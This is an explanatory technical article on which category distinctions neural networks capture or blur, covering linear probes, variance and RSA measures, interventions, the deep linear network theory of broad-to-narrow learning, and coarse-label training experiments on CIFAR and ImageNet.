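# Coarse and Fine Categories in Neural Networks: Which Distinctions Learned Features Capture and Which They Blur

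## Features, categories and what it means to capture a distinction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Between the input and the answer, the network computes other numbers that carry information about the input. These internal numbers are usually very different for a photograph of a beagle and one of a lorry. They are more similar for a beagle and a greyhound, and the difference between a typical beagle and an odd-looking one may be hard to find at all. Research on coarse and fine categories examines which of these differences remain inside a trained network, how strong they are, and whether they affect what the network does.

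### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The resulting list is the layer's activation vector for that input. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the vector has 768 entries, so at each layer every token (a word or piece of a word) becomes a point in 768-dimensional space, called the token's *representation* at that layer.

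Four kinds of network come up repeatedly in this research. Image classifiers learn from labelled photographs. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, assigns each image to one of ImageNet's thousand classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with captions. Meta's DINOv2 learned from images without labels or captions. Language models learn to predict the next token of a text.

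A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as an image containing fur or a sentence being in French. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions of it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including arbitrary combinations such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has found but people haven't. The third, which they adopted tentatively, counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single neuron, meaning one entry of the activation vector.

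Most researchers model a feature as a direction in activation space. If features 1, 2, … have directions W₁, W₂, … and occur with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Directions are also plausible because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along a direction. A later neuron can therefore detect a feature stored this way in a single step, while a more complicated code would take several layers to decode.

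Feature directions need not be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions, and when the features were rare enough, their directions formed a pentagon. They call this *superposition*. It causes interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Narrow categories are numerous and individually rare, so they are natural candidates for superposition.

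Researchers still disagree about how far features can be described as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak claim, that some features are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. They list counterexamples to the strong claim, such as language models placing the days of the week around a circle. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a feature can take up several dimensions and still behave linearly, as long as it combines with other features by addition and gets stronger by scaling. On that view, the circle is only a small problem for the methods below, which mostly look for one chosen distinction at a time.

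### Coarse and fine categories

A *coarse* category is a broad class, such as animal, and *fine* categories are the narrower classes inside it. The terms are relative, so dog is fine compared with animal but coarse compared with beagle. Psychologists name three levels, which Tanaka and Taylor (1991) list as superordinate (animal, furniture), basic (dog, chair) and subordinate (beagle, desk chair). Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) singled out the basic level in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, arguing that its categories are the most differentiated from one another.

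*Granularity* is how finely a set of categories or features divides the inputs. A network's granularity is not given in advance. In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether greyhound is then a concept of its own or a variation on dog. The essay gives the example of a network that handles coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, six features (red, blue, green, circle, triangle, square) describe everything the network does. A method that looks for many features could just as well return nine, one for each combination such as "red circle", and both lists would fit the data. This matters a good deal for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a long list of candidate features, because researchers choose the length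 of the list.

### Present, prominent and used

The claim that a network "captures" the difference between beagles and greyhounds can mean three things. The difference may be *present*, meaning that the right tool can recover it from the activations. It may be *prominent*, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation among the activations. Or the network may *use* it, meaning that changing it in the activations changes the output. Probes and clustering test for presence, variance and distance are measures of prominence, and showing use requires intervening on the activations. A distinction is *blurred* when a measurement cannot recover it reliably, so whether it counts as blurred depends on the measurement.

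A distinction can be present in a layer without being prominent, as a made-up layer with two dimensions shows. Suppose that beagles lie on average at the point (10, 1), greyhounds at (10, −1), Siamese cats at (−10, 1) and Persians at (−10, −1). The first axis separates dogs from cats, and the second separates the breeds within each species. Real dog and cat breeds are unlikely to share an axis, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic. Individual animals vary around these averages with normally distributed noise of the same size on both axes.

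The usual test for presence is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method and compared probes to thermometers, because they take a reading without disturbing the network. For an activation vector h the probe computes Wh + b, which gives one score per class, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. In the example, the best probe for breed just checks whether the second coordinate is above or below zero, and it errs whenever noise carries an animal across the line. The normal distribution gives the error rates:

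| Noise (standard deviation) | Errors on dog or cat | Errors on breed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically none | practically none |
| 1 | practically none | 16% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 37% |
| 10 | 16% | 46% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the first row, the difference between breeds is a tenth the size of the difference between species, but the probe still recovers both almost perfectly because each breed sits ten standard deviations from the boundary. With noise of 1, the probe gets the breed wrong for about one animal in six. By the third row, breed accuracy has dropped sharply, while species accuracy has barely changed. How well the probe recovers a distinction depends on the distinction's size relative to the noise along its own axis, not relative to other distinctions.

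Averaging can also make categories look more distinct. If a feature's value has noise of 1 in each photograph of a beagle, its mean over 100 such photographs has noise of only 0.1. A study that compares category averages can therefore find clear separation between breeds that a probe often confuses when classifying single photographs.

Real probes are harder to interpret than this one. A probe measures how accessible a distinction is to a simple classifier, not whether the information exists. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, so any information ResNet-50 has about a beagle is already in the pixels. But when Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict the ImageNet classes, the error was 99% on the raw pixels and fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last layer they probed. A good score can also overstate the effect of training.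 On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random, so an untrained copy of the network is a sensible comparison.

A poor score can also mislead if the researcher tests for the wrong distinction. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but in different categories from the ones the researchers first tried. Lee and colleagues conclude that any claim about a linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs, and this seems right for claims about granularity too.

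### Variance and distance

Prominence is measured by variance, and the standard tool for finding the most prominent directions is *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. In the four-group example, the group averages have variance 10² = 100 on the first axis, species, and 1² = 1 on the second, breed. The species axis therefore accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the between-group variance. This figure is the same for every row of the table, so it does not show whether breed is recoverable. A researcher who kept only the first component would lose the breed distinction entirely, even where a probe could have recovered it without error.

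Clustering, which groups points by nearness without using labels, shares some of this limitation. If it returns the four breeds, they are present. But if it is set to find two clusters and there is little noise, it will return dogs and cats, which is not evidence that breed is absent. Similar lopsidedness also occurs outside this example, whose numbers were chosen for convenience. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that computed two properties of its input perfectly, although one took up about ten times as much variance as the other.

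Distances between vectors also reflect the coarse distinction more than the fine one. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). In the example, the similarity is 0.98 between beagles and greyhounds and −0.98 between beagles and Siamese cats. These values depend on where zero is. If every animal is given a third coordinate of 1,000, all the similarities rise above 0.999, even though that coordinate is the same for every animal.

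*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares systems using tables of distances between items. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe its three steps in *Representational geometry*. Researchers record the activation pattern for each item, compute a dissimilarity for every pair of items, and correlate the resulting table with one from another system, which may be a second network, a brain region or a set of human judgements. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require matching neurons between the two systems. The table also holds detail that a probe score lacks, since two classes can be separable whether their members form tight clumps, long lines or one loose cloud.

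RSA barely detects breed, though, when it is applied to the four group averages. The distance is 2 between breeds of the same species and 20 or slightly more across species. These six distances have a correlation above 0.999 with those from a network that encodes only species, and about −0.5 with those from a network that encodes only breed. The second correlation is negative because, in this balanced design, pairs that match on the breed axis always differ in species. RSA therefore makes the network look like a pure species detector, even though breed can be read perfectly from the same points.

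Rescaling would change that result. Dividing each axis by its standard deviation, called whitening, turns the long thin rectangle of groups into nearly a square, so breed then counts as much as species. A linear regression on the activations still fits exactly as well as before. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) uses this contrast to separate the effect of preprocessing on RSA from the information available to regression. Any RSA result about categories can depend on how the researchers scaled the activations, so the scaling is worth checking.

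Another problem in language models is that the direction with the most variance may have little to do with categories of any kind. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They trace it to "massive activations", huge values in a few entries of the vector at a few token positions, which can be largely independent of the input. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. A reconstruction could therefore lose a fine distinction while still explaining nearly all of the total variance.

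### Interventions

Neither a probe nor a variance figure can show that a network uses a distinction. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but deleting that unit does not change the output.

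In larger networks, researchers have to intervene and watch the output. One common method, *activation patching*, runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. Another, which Elazar and colleagues called *amnesic probing*, removes the information that a probe relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits them with using this method in 2021 to make explicit that how well a probe does need not reflect how much the information matters to the task.

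*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports that the information probes can decode and the information a model uses differed in both directions in one vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and keeps a vector for each. The model was fine-tuned to count black shapes. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing shapes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet copying a single shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. With more shapes, copying vectors moved the answer towards the source image's count but didn't reliably reach it. The middle-layer vectors therefore probably carry a rough signal about the count, which isn't precise enough for a probe to predict the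 exact number accurately. The experiment patched only 20 pairs of toy images in one model, but it is enough to show that probe accuracy can't be treated as a measure of whether a model uses the information.

Variance is no better a stand-in. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the eight directions of GPT-2's activations that held about 95% of the variance and removed the rest. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 of the 768 directions, which held about 99.9% of the variance, still roughly tripled it. The test set was small, but effects this large hardly depend on that. GPT-2 is among the models in which Delisle and Tan found massive activations, with 97% of the variance along one direction in the middle layer, so most of what Salfati kept was probably not category information. The result therefore doesn't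 show that GPT-2 ignores its broad distinctions in favour of its fine ones.

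## Theory: why networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones

The example of dogs and cats assumed that the gap between species was ten times the gap between breeds. Training often produces a similar imbalance on its own. The best-developed explanation comes from a network too simple for practical use, whose learning equations Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved exactly in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The more of the training data a distinction explains, the sooner this network learns it, and in data with a tree structure, broad distinctions explain the most.

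### Splitting a table into distinctions

The network is a *deep linear network*, meaning that its layers compute only weighted sums. The input x identifies an item, such as a robin. One weight matrix turns x into hidden activations, h = W₁x, and a second turns those into a prediction of the item's properties, ŷ = W₂h. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns.

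The training data are a table with a row for each property and a column for each item, holding 1 where the item has the property and 0 elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues use four living things. This example uses eight, which is enough to show three levels of distinction. The items are two birds (swan, robin), two fish (shark, goldfish), two trees (oak, holly) and two flowers (sunflower, daisy). All eight grow. Animals move and plants have roots. Birds fly, fish swim, trees have bark and flowers have petals. Each item also has one unique property. There are 15 properties in total, and each item has four of them.

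*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) rewrites the table O as a sum of simple patterns, called modes:

O = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives every item a position, u gives every property a position, and the singular value s measures the strength of the pattern. One mode of this table has v = +0.35 for all four animals and −0.35 for all four plants. Its u is large for moving, smaller for flying and swimming, and negative for the plant properties. This mode represents the distinction between animals and plants and the properties that tend to go with it. Other modes separate birds from fish, trees from flowers, and the two items within each of those groups.

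Because the modes follow the tree, we can find the singular values by counting shared properties. A robin has four properties and shares three of them with a swan, two with each fish and one with each plant. The score of a distinction is the sum of the robin's overlaps with everything on its own side, itself included, minus the sum of its overlaps with the other side. Animals against plants scores 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 7, birds against fish 4 + 3 − 4 = 3, and robin against swan 4 − 3 = 1. One more mode weights all eight items equally and scores 15. The singular values are the square roots of these scores.

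### How a distinction grows

When the initial weights are small, each mode grows almost independently of the others. Let c be a mode's strength in the first layer and d its strength in the second. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd),

where the time constant τ is longer for a lower learning rate. Each layer's progress depends on the strength of the other layer, because the error signal for the first passes through the second, and the second can only work with what the first sends it. Small initial weights keep c and d roughly equal, so the overall strength a = cd follows

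τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow while a is small, then fast, and it levels off as a approaches s. From a starting strength a₀ the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

The early growth is exponential at a rate of 2s/τ, so doubling the singular value halves the time a mode needs to grow by any given factor. It reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). The logarithm varies little, so learning time is close to proportional to 1/s. For the eight living things, a starting strength of 0.0001 gives these results:

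| Distinction | Singular value | Time to half strength | Share of final strength at 2.4τ | At 3.5τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all items alike) | 3.87 | 1.4τ | 100% | 100% |
| Animal or plant | 2.65 | 1.9τ | 93% | 100% |
| Bird or fish, tree or flower | 1.73 | 2.8τ | 19% | 91% |
| The two items of a pair | 1.00 | 4.6τ | 1% | 10% |

A network with one weight matrix ends up with the same predictions but doesn't learn in this order. If its modes start from zero, each grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) and reaches half its final strength at about 0.7τ, whatever its singular value s.

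In the two-layer network, the hidden representations start out nearly identical, then split first into animals and plants, next into kinds, and finally into single items. Saxe and colleagues call this *progressive differentiation*. Psychologists had described a similar order in children, and earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had reproduced it.

Even before the first split, the network goes through a stage of giving every item the average answer. In the example, it would predict 25% for flying for all eight items. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved for their hierarchical task that deep linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants added to the weighted sums) learn this average first. They observed the same stage in image networks and in people who practised the task over three days.

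Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. No goldfish in the table flies, but the average mode adds 0.25 to the prediction that a goldfish flies, and the animal mode adds another 0.25 because half the animals fly. The mode that separates birds from fish, which the network learns later, contributes −0.5 and cancels both. The prediction therefore climbs to about 0.40 while the network has learned "animal" but still treats all animals much the same, and then it falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them to children's belief that worms have bones.

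### When the broad distinction does not come first

A tree with more levels or branches follows the same pattern. In a regular tree with P items, the squared singular value at level l is

P(Δₗ/Mₗ + Δₗ₊₁/Mₗ₊₁ + …),

where Mₗ is the number of branches at that level and Δₗ is the extra overlap between items that share a branch there. For animals and plants this is 8(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 7, as before. A broad distinction collects the contributions of all the levels below it and adds its own, so piling properties onto narrow categories cannot reverse the order. If each of the eight items had ten private properties instead of one, the singular values for the three levels would be 4.00, 3.46 and 3.16. The network would learn them closer together, but still from broad to narrow.

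The order can reverse if categories have opposite properties. Suppose the overlap between birds and fish, and between trees and flowers, were −1 instead of 2, and animals and plants had no overlap. (Overlaps can be negative when the table marks a missing property as −1.) Birds against fish would then score 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and animals against plants only 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, so the network would learn the middle level first. Saxe and colleagues offer this as one way an advantage for basic-level categories could arise.

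Some distinctions cut across the tree. Suppose one member of each pair is large for its kind (swan, shark, oak, sunflower) and the other is small, and the table includes "large" and "small" as two more properties. The mode that separates large from small then has a singular value of √5, or 2.24. The network therefore learns it after the split between animals and plants but before the split between birds and fish, although it divides even the closest pairs in the tree. "Broad" in this theory means covering many items and many properties together, whatever the position in a taxonomy. Tests that use only distinctions from a standard taxonomy may therefore miss others that the network learned earlier.

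### Weak distinctions and noise

A network can miss a fine distinction simply because training stops too early, as the table of learning times shows. At 3.5τ, the network has learned the kinds well but has barely begun to separate a robin from a swan. Engineers often stop early on purpose because the weakest modes in real data can be mostly noise. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) explains why this should work in deep linear networks, which learn the weakest modes last. Stopping early also loses distinctions that are real but weak.

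Training for longer does not always help. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, studied what a network can learn from a table with random noise in every cell. They found a sharp threshold below which a true mode cannot be detected in the training data. In large tables, the threshold is σ(number of items × number of properties)^¼, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This formula is only a rough guide for the eight living things, but with σ = 0.5 it gives 1.65. The kinds, at 1.73, would be just above the threshold, and single items, at 1.00, would be below it. More data helps because averaging repeated observations of the same items reduces σ.

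The same threshold underlies the definition of *category coherence* in Saxe and colleagues' paper. They consider a category of K_o items and K_f properties inside a table of N_o items and N_f properties. An item in the category has each of the category's properties with probability p, while everywhere else in the table properties occur with a lower probability q. The coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f).

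The first factor compares the signal in one cell with the noise, and the second measures the size of the category. Coherence, C, is the square of the ratio of the category's singular value to the threshold, so the network learns nothing about the category when C is 1 or less. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 30 items and 30 properties then has a coherence of 0.71, so the network does not learn it.

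Saxe and colleagues say that a network can easily learn a category of 40 items and 40 properties, which has a coherence of 1.26. This seems too optimistic, because by the formula in their supplement, the property pattern that the network learns would have a cosine similarity of only 0.43 with the true pattern. For a category of 80 items and 80 properties, the similarity would be 0.88.

Training can also add noise, since it usually estimates each update from a small random batch of data. According to *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), this noise can keep some weak modes from ever growing, even when their singular values in the data are above zero.

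A distinction that the network has not yet learned may still be present in its activations. An item's coordinate along a mode in the hidden layer is √a × v. So a starting strength of 0.0001 multiplies v by 0.01, compared with 1.63 for the fully learned difference between animals and plants. A linear probe on noise-free activations could still tell a robin from a swan from the start of training. The theory predicts how prominent a distinction is in the activations, but whether a probe can recover a faint one depends on the noise, as it did for the dog and cat breeds.

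Fine distinctions also add up to a substantial share of the variance. At the end of training, the axis separating animals from plants spreads the items more widely than any other single axis, but it accounts for only 26% of the variance among them. The two axes for kinds together account for 34%, and the four for single items account for 40%.

### What the theory assumes

The exact solution needs small initial weights, a low learning rate, squared error, linear units and whitened inputs (uncorrelated and equally variable). *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, adds that the initial weights must already line up with the modes of the data. Saxe and colleagues' simulations suggest that small random weights come close enough to meeting this condition.

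Large initial weights can put a wide network in the "lazy regime", where training behaves as if it were linear, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes. With whitened inputs, all modes should then grow at about the same rate, as they do in the network with one weight matrix, so the broad-to-narrow order would largely disappear.

Saxe and colleagues' model assumes whitened inputs, which is unrealistic for photographs. Because these inputs have no structure, the network learns the tree from the properties it has to predict. In an ordinary image classifier, any tree has to come from the images instead, because the labels are separate classes with nothing to indicate that a beagle is closer to a greyhound than to a lorry.

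Rubruck and colleagues showed that the exact solution still holds for inputs that aren't white if the similarities among inputs and those among outputs share the same modes. With one image per class, no two labels overlap, so the condition always holds. Each mode's learning speed then depends on its singular value in the images. If animals as a group look different from vehicles, the network should separate them early even though no label mentions either group.

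Linearity is the hardest assumption to relax. For deep ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) proves a bias towards simple, low-rank weights as training leaves its first plateau. Researchers have seen several plateaus in a row in these networks, but only in experiments. Nonlinear networks are also biased towards features that are simple to compute, which is a separate reason for learning one distinction before another, and a linear model cannot show this bias.

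### Tests in nonlinear networks

Small language models have shown the same order of learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". Within 20 passes through the training data, the model had learned which sentences call for an animal and which for a plant. Finer groups, such as things that live in water, emerged between passes 40 and 200. In a separate test, a model learned to tell two common classes apart before it could recognise two rare ones. The theory predicts this too, because a rare category has a small singular value. Zhao and Thrampoulidis derived the 1/s law for a simplified version of their model with squared error. They observed the same order with cross-entropy, the loss that language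 models use, but did not prove it.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott built an artificial language with three nested levels of word class (*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, 2026). In one small transformer, the broad classes had formed by training step 24,000, the middle ones by 69,000 and the narrow ones by 134,000. A hundred more models with different random starts learned to predict the classes in the same order.

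The models also made a mistake like the flying-goldfish one. At step 15,000, one model's 40 most probable next words were exactly the 40 words of the correct broad class, but its ranking mixed the narrow classes together. It therefore ranked some sequences that never occur in the language above others that do. These models had only four-dimensional word vectors, and the experiment tested the order of learning, not the 1/s law.

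There is less evidence from models trained on ordinary text. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small through training and found that, for a given grammatical construction, behaviour typical of a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to single words. The changes were abrupt and came one after another, as the theory's S-shaped curves would suggest. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that a larger model, OLMo-7B, reached 80% of its final agreement with human categories within the first 10% of training.

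In vision, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that early layers separated broad groups of classes quite well after a few epochs. Filus and Żarski studied training in more detail in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025). They trained six networks on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, and compared the classes by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors in the final layer. After five epochs, the similarities in ResNet18 already formed clear blocks for animals and artefacts. The pattern was much weaker in SwinV2, a transformer, but by epoch 200 the two networks' patterns looked almost the same. Since the labels contained no hierarchy, this fits the prediction that a classifier can learn one from the images.

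The errors took longer to follow the broad distinctions. At epoch 5, another of the networks, MobileNetV2, still mostly confused classes that had little in common, even on typical photographs. A broad distinction can therefore show up clearly in a network's weights before the network's answers reliably reflect it.

The networks' agreement with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, rose mostly in about the first 25 epochs, while accuracy kept improving for another 25 to 75. After the early rise, the networks began to push their most similar classes apart. Filus and Żarski suggest that this reduces confusion between those classes. It is also a step towards neural collapse, in which each class's last-layer representations tend to shrink towards a single point late in training.

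## Experiments that change the training labels

An ordinary image classifier can separate animals from artefacts early in training, even though its labels contain no hierarchy. Researchers have also trained networks on broad labels only, to see whether they still distinguish the narrow classes within each label. The result depends mostly on how similar the merged classes are. A network trained with one label for airplanes and dogs can still represent the two very differently, while one trained with a single label for several kinds of invertebrate mixes up crabs and lobsters.

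### Why coarse labels should merge fine classes

Training usually continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020 that neural collapse occurs during this late phase. The features of images in the same class converge towards a single point, while the class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart.

The usual measure of the shrinkage is

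NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes. The matrix Σ_W describes how widely images scatter around the average of their own class, and Σ_B describes how widely the class averages scatter around the overall average. The symbol † stands for a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. In one dimension, NC₁ is just the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, divided again by C. It falls towards zero as the classes collapse.

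Complete collapse would erase the fine classes. If every photograph of a dog is represented by the same point, no probe can distinguish beagles from greyhounds. Most mathematical work on neural collapse implies that this should happen whatever the images look like, because it uses a simplified model in which training can move each image's last-layer representation freely and only the labels affect the result.

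NC₁ can be near zero even when the fine classes remain separate, because the pseudo-inverse ignores every direction in which the averages of the labelled classes are the same. In the earlier example, the two dog breeds lay at (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the two cat breeds at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). If the labels are just "dog" and "cat", the class averages differ only along the first axis. With noise of 0.1, NC₁ is ½ × 0.1²/10² = 0.00005, which looks like near-total collapse, but a probe could still identify the breed from the second axis with almost no errors.

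### Ten classes from five labels

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The researchers merged the classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the five labels until it made no errors on the training images and the standard measures indicated neural collapse.

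The collapse was incomplete. The last-layer vectors for an airplane and a dog ended up much closer together than those for two images with different labels, but the vectors for two airplanes were closer still. The ten original classes had formed clusters early in training, and the two classes in each pair moved closer together only later.

To find out how much of the original structure was left, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the ten classes without their labels. For each of the five labels, they reduced the training images' vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE (a method that tries to keep near neighbours together) and divided the result into two clusters, giving ten in total. They then trained a linear probe to predict an image's cluster from its full vector, matched the clusters to the true classes, and tested the probe on new images. It chose the right class more than 93% of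 the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

The structure also remained after a run of 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The evidence for this is a map of the distances between classes and a t-SNE plot of one pair rather than a probe score, so it's unclear whether the probe would have done equally well.

Yang and colleagues made the clustering easier by setting it to find exactly two clusters under each label, which matched the number of hidden classes. Someone who didn't know that number would have had to choose one, and the clustering might then have split airplanes into several kinds.

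The choice of pairs probably matters more. An airplane and a dog have few features in common that distinguish them from a cat and a ship. To sort photographs into "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", a network therefore has to tell dogs from cats and airplanes from ships. Learning the five labels still required many of the fine distinctions in the original ten-class task.

Yang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network with one trained layer. The inputs come from four clouds of points whose centres are at right angles to one another, and each label covers two clouds. After training, the network represents two points from the same cloud much more similarly than two points from different clouds with the same label. The proof has the same limitation as the experiment, because the clouds that share a label are at right angles and so are as unrelated as airplanes and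 dogs.

The result also depended on the architecture. DenseNet, another image classifier, kept the ten classes apart as ResNet-18 did, but VGG, an older design, did not separate the merged classes even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

A reverse experiment randomly split each of the ten classes into two, giving 20 labels but no systematic visual difference between the two halves of a class. The network again formed ten clusters early on. By the end of training, it had largely separated the 20 labels on the training images, but the ten-class pattern was still visible. Both experiments suggest that the images shape the representation first and the labels reshape it later.

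### Merging classes that look alike

CIFAR-100 divides its 100 classes into 20 groups of five related ones. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 group labels, it separated only some of the classes that shared a label. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but stayed separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped, while the other three classes in their group were more distinct. When the researchers instead assigned the classes to 20 random groups, the network separated the classes within each group much better.

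That comparison relies on t-SNE plots, which can distort the gaps between clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, made a similar comparison with numerical scores and larger images. They used BREEDS, a set of hierarchies built from ImageNet classes, in which classes under the same heading share some visual features. One of these hierarchies has 13 broad classes, each containing four narrow ones. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on the broad labels, clustered the images within each broad class, and scored how well the clusters matched the narrow classes, with 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for a perfect one.

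With the natural hierarchy, the scores were low but above zero throughout the network. When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the narrow classes to the 13 labels at random, the scores rose substantially, especially in the later layers. This happened in both a VGG network and ResNet-50, so the failure of VGG on CIFAR-10 may not be typical of VGG networks.

These experiments suggest that when the narrow classes under a broad label share visible features, a network can learn the label by detecting those features and ignoring the rest. When the classes share none, the simplest solution may be to learn separate features for each class and combine them at the end. This would explain why training on random groups preserves the distinctions between narrow classes better than training on natural groups.

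The fine classes can be recoverable from a network's features even when clustering scores are low, because clustering tests whether the classes form separate clumps, which is a stricter requirement. A linear probe's accuracy on the fine classes rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores went up and down between neighbouring layers. Vision transformers also had lower clustering scores than ResNets of similar accuracy. Two training runs with similar scores often grouped the images quite differently.

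### A study that found the fine classes disappearing

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, measured how much a small neural network could learn about the fine classes from the activations. They defined the *usable information* that a representation Z contains about a class Y as

I_u(Z; Y) = H(Y) − L_CE.

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the representation. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss of the decoder, a small network, when it predicts the class of new images from Z. Both are measured in bits, so for ten equally common classes, H(Y) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

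Kleinman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, one for the even-numbered classes (airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships) and one for the odd-numbered classes. A representation that held only this label would still contain 1 bit about the ten classes, because the label narrows ten possibilities down to five. The usable information about the ten classes rose early in training, then fell back to this 1-bit minimum by around epoch 100.

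This seems to conflict with the recovery of ten classes from five labels, since the odd and even groups are arbitrary too. The gap is large, because a decoder that was right 93% of the time would give about 2.7 bits if its probabilities were well calibrated and its errors were spread evenly over the other classes.

Kleinman and colleagues saw the information about the ten classes fall only with small batches (128 images or fewer) and high learning rates. At an initial learning rate of 0.01, it rose and did not fall afterward. But Yang and colleagues' main experiment used an initial learning rate of 0.1, the same as the run in which the information disappeared, so the learning rate alone can't explain the disagreement.

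One task had two labels with five classes each, the other had five labels with two classes each, and a network may be able to discard more in the two-label task. The measurements also differed. Usable information is a lower bound on the information in the representation, and this decoder was small, heavily regularised, and trained on only 7,500 images at a time. It could have missed differences that were tiny compared with the gap between the two labels, whereas t-SNE depends mainly on near neighbours and can reveal small gaps. Running both tests on the same network would show whether the tasks or the measurements caused the disagreement.

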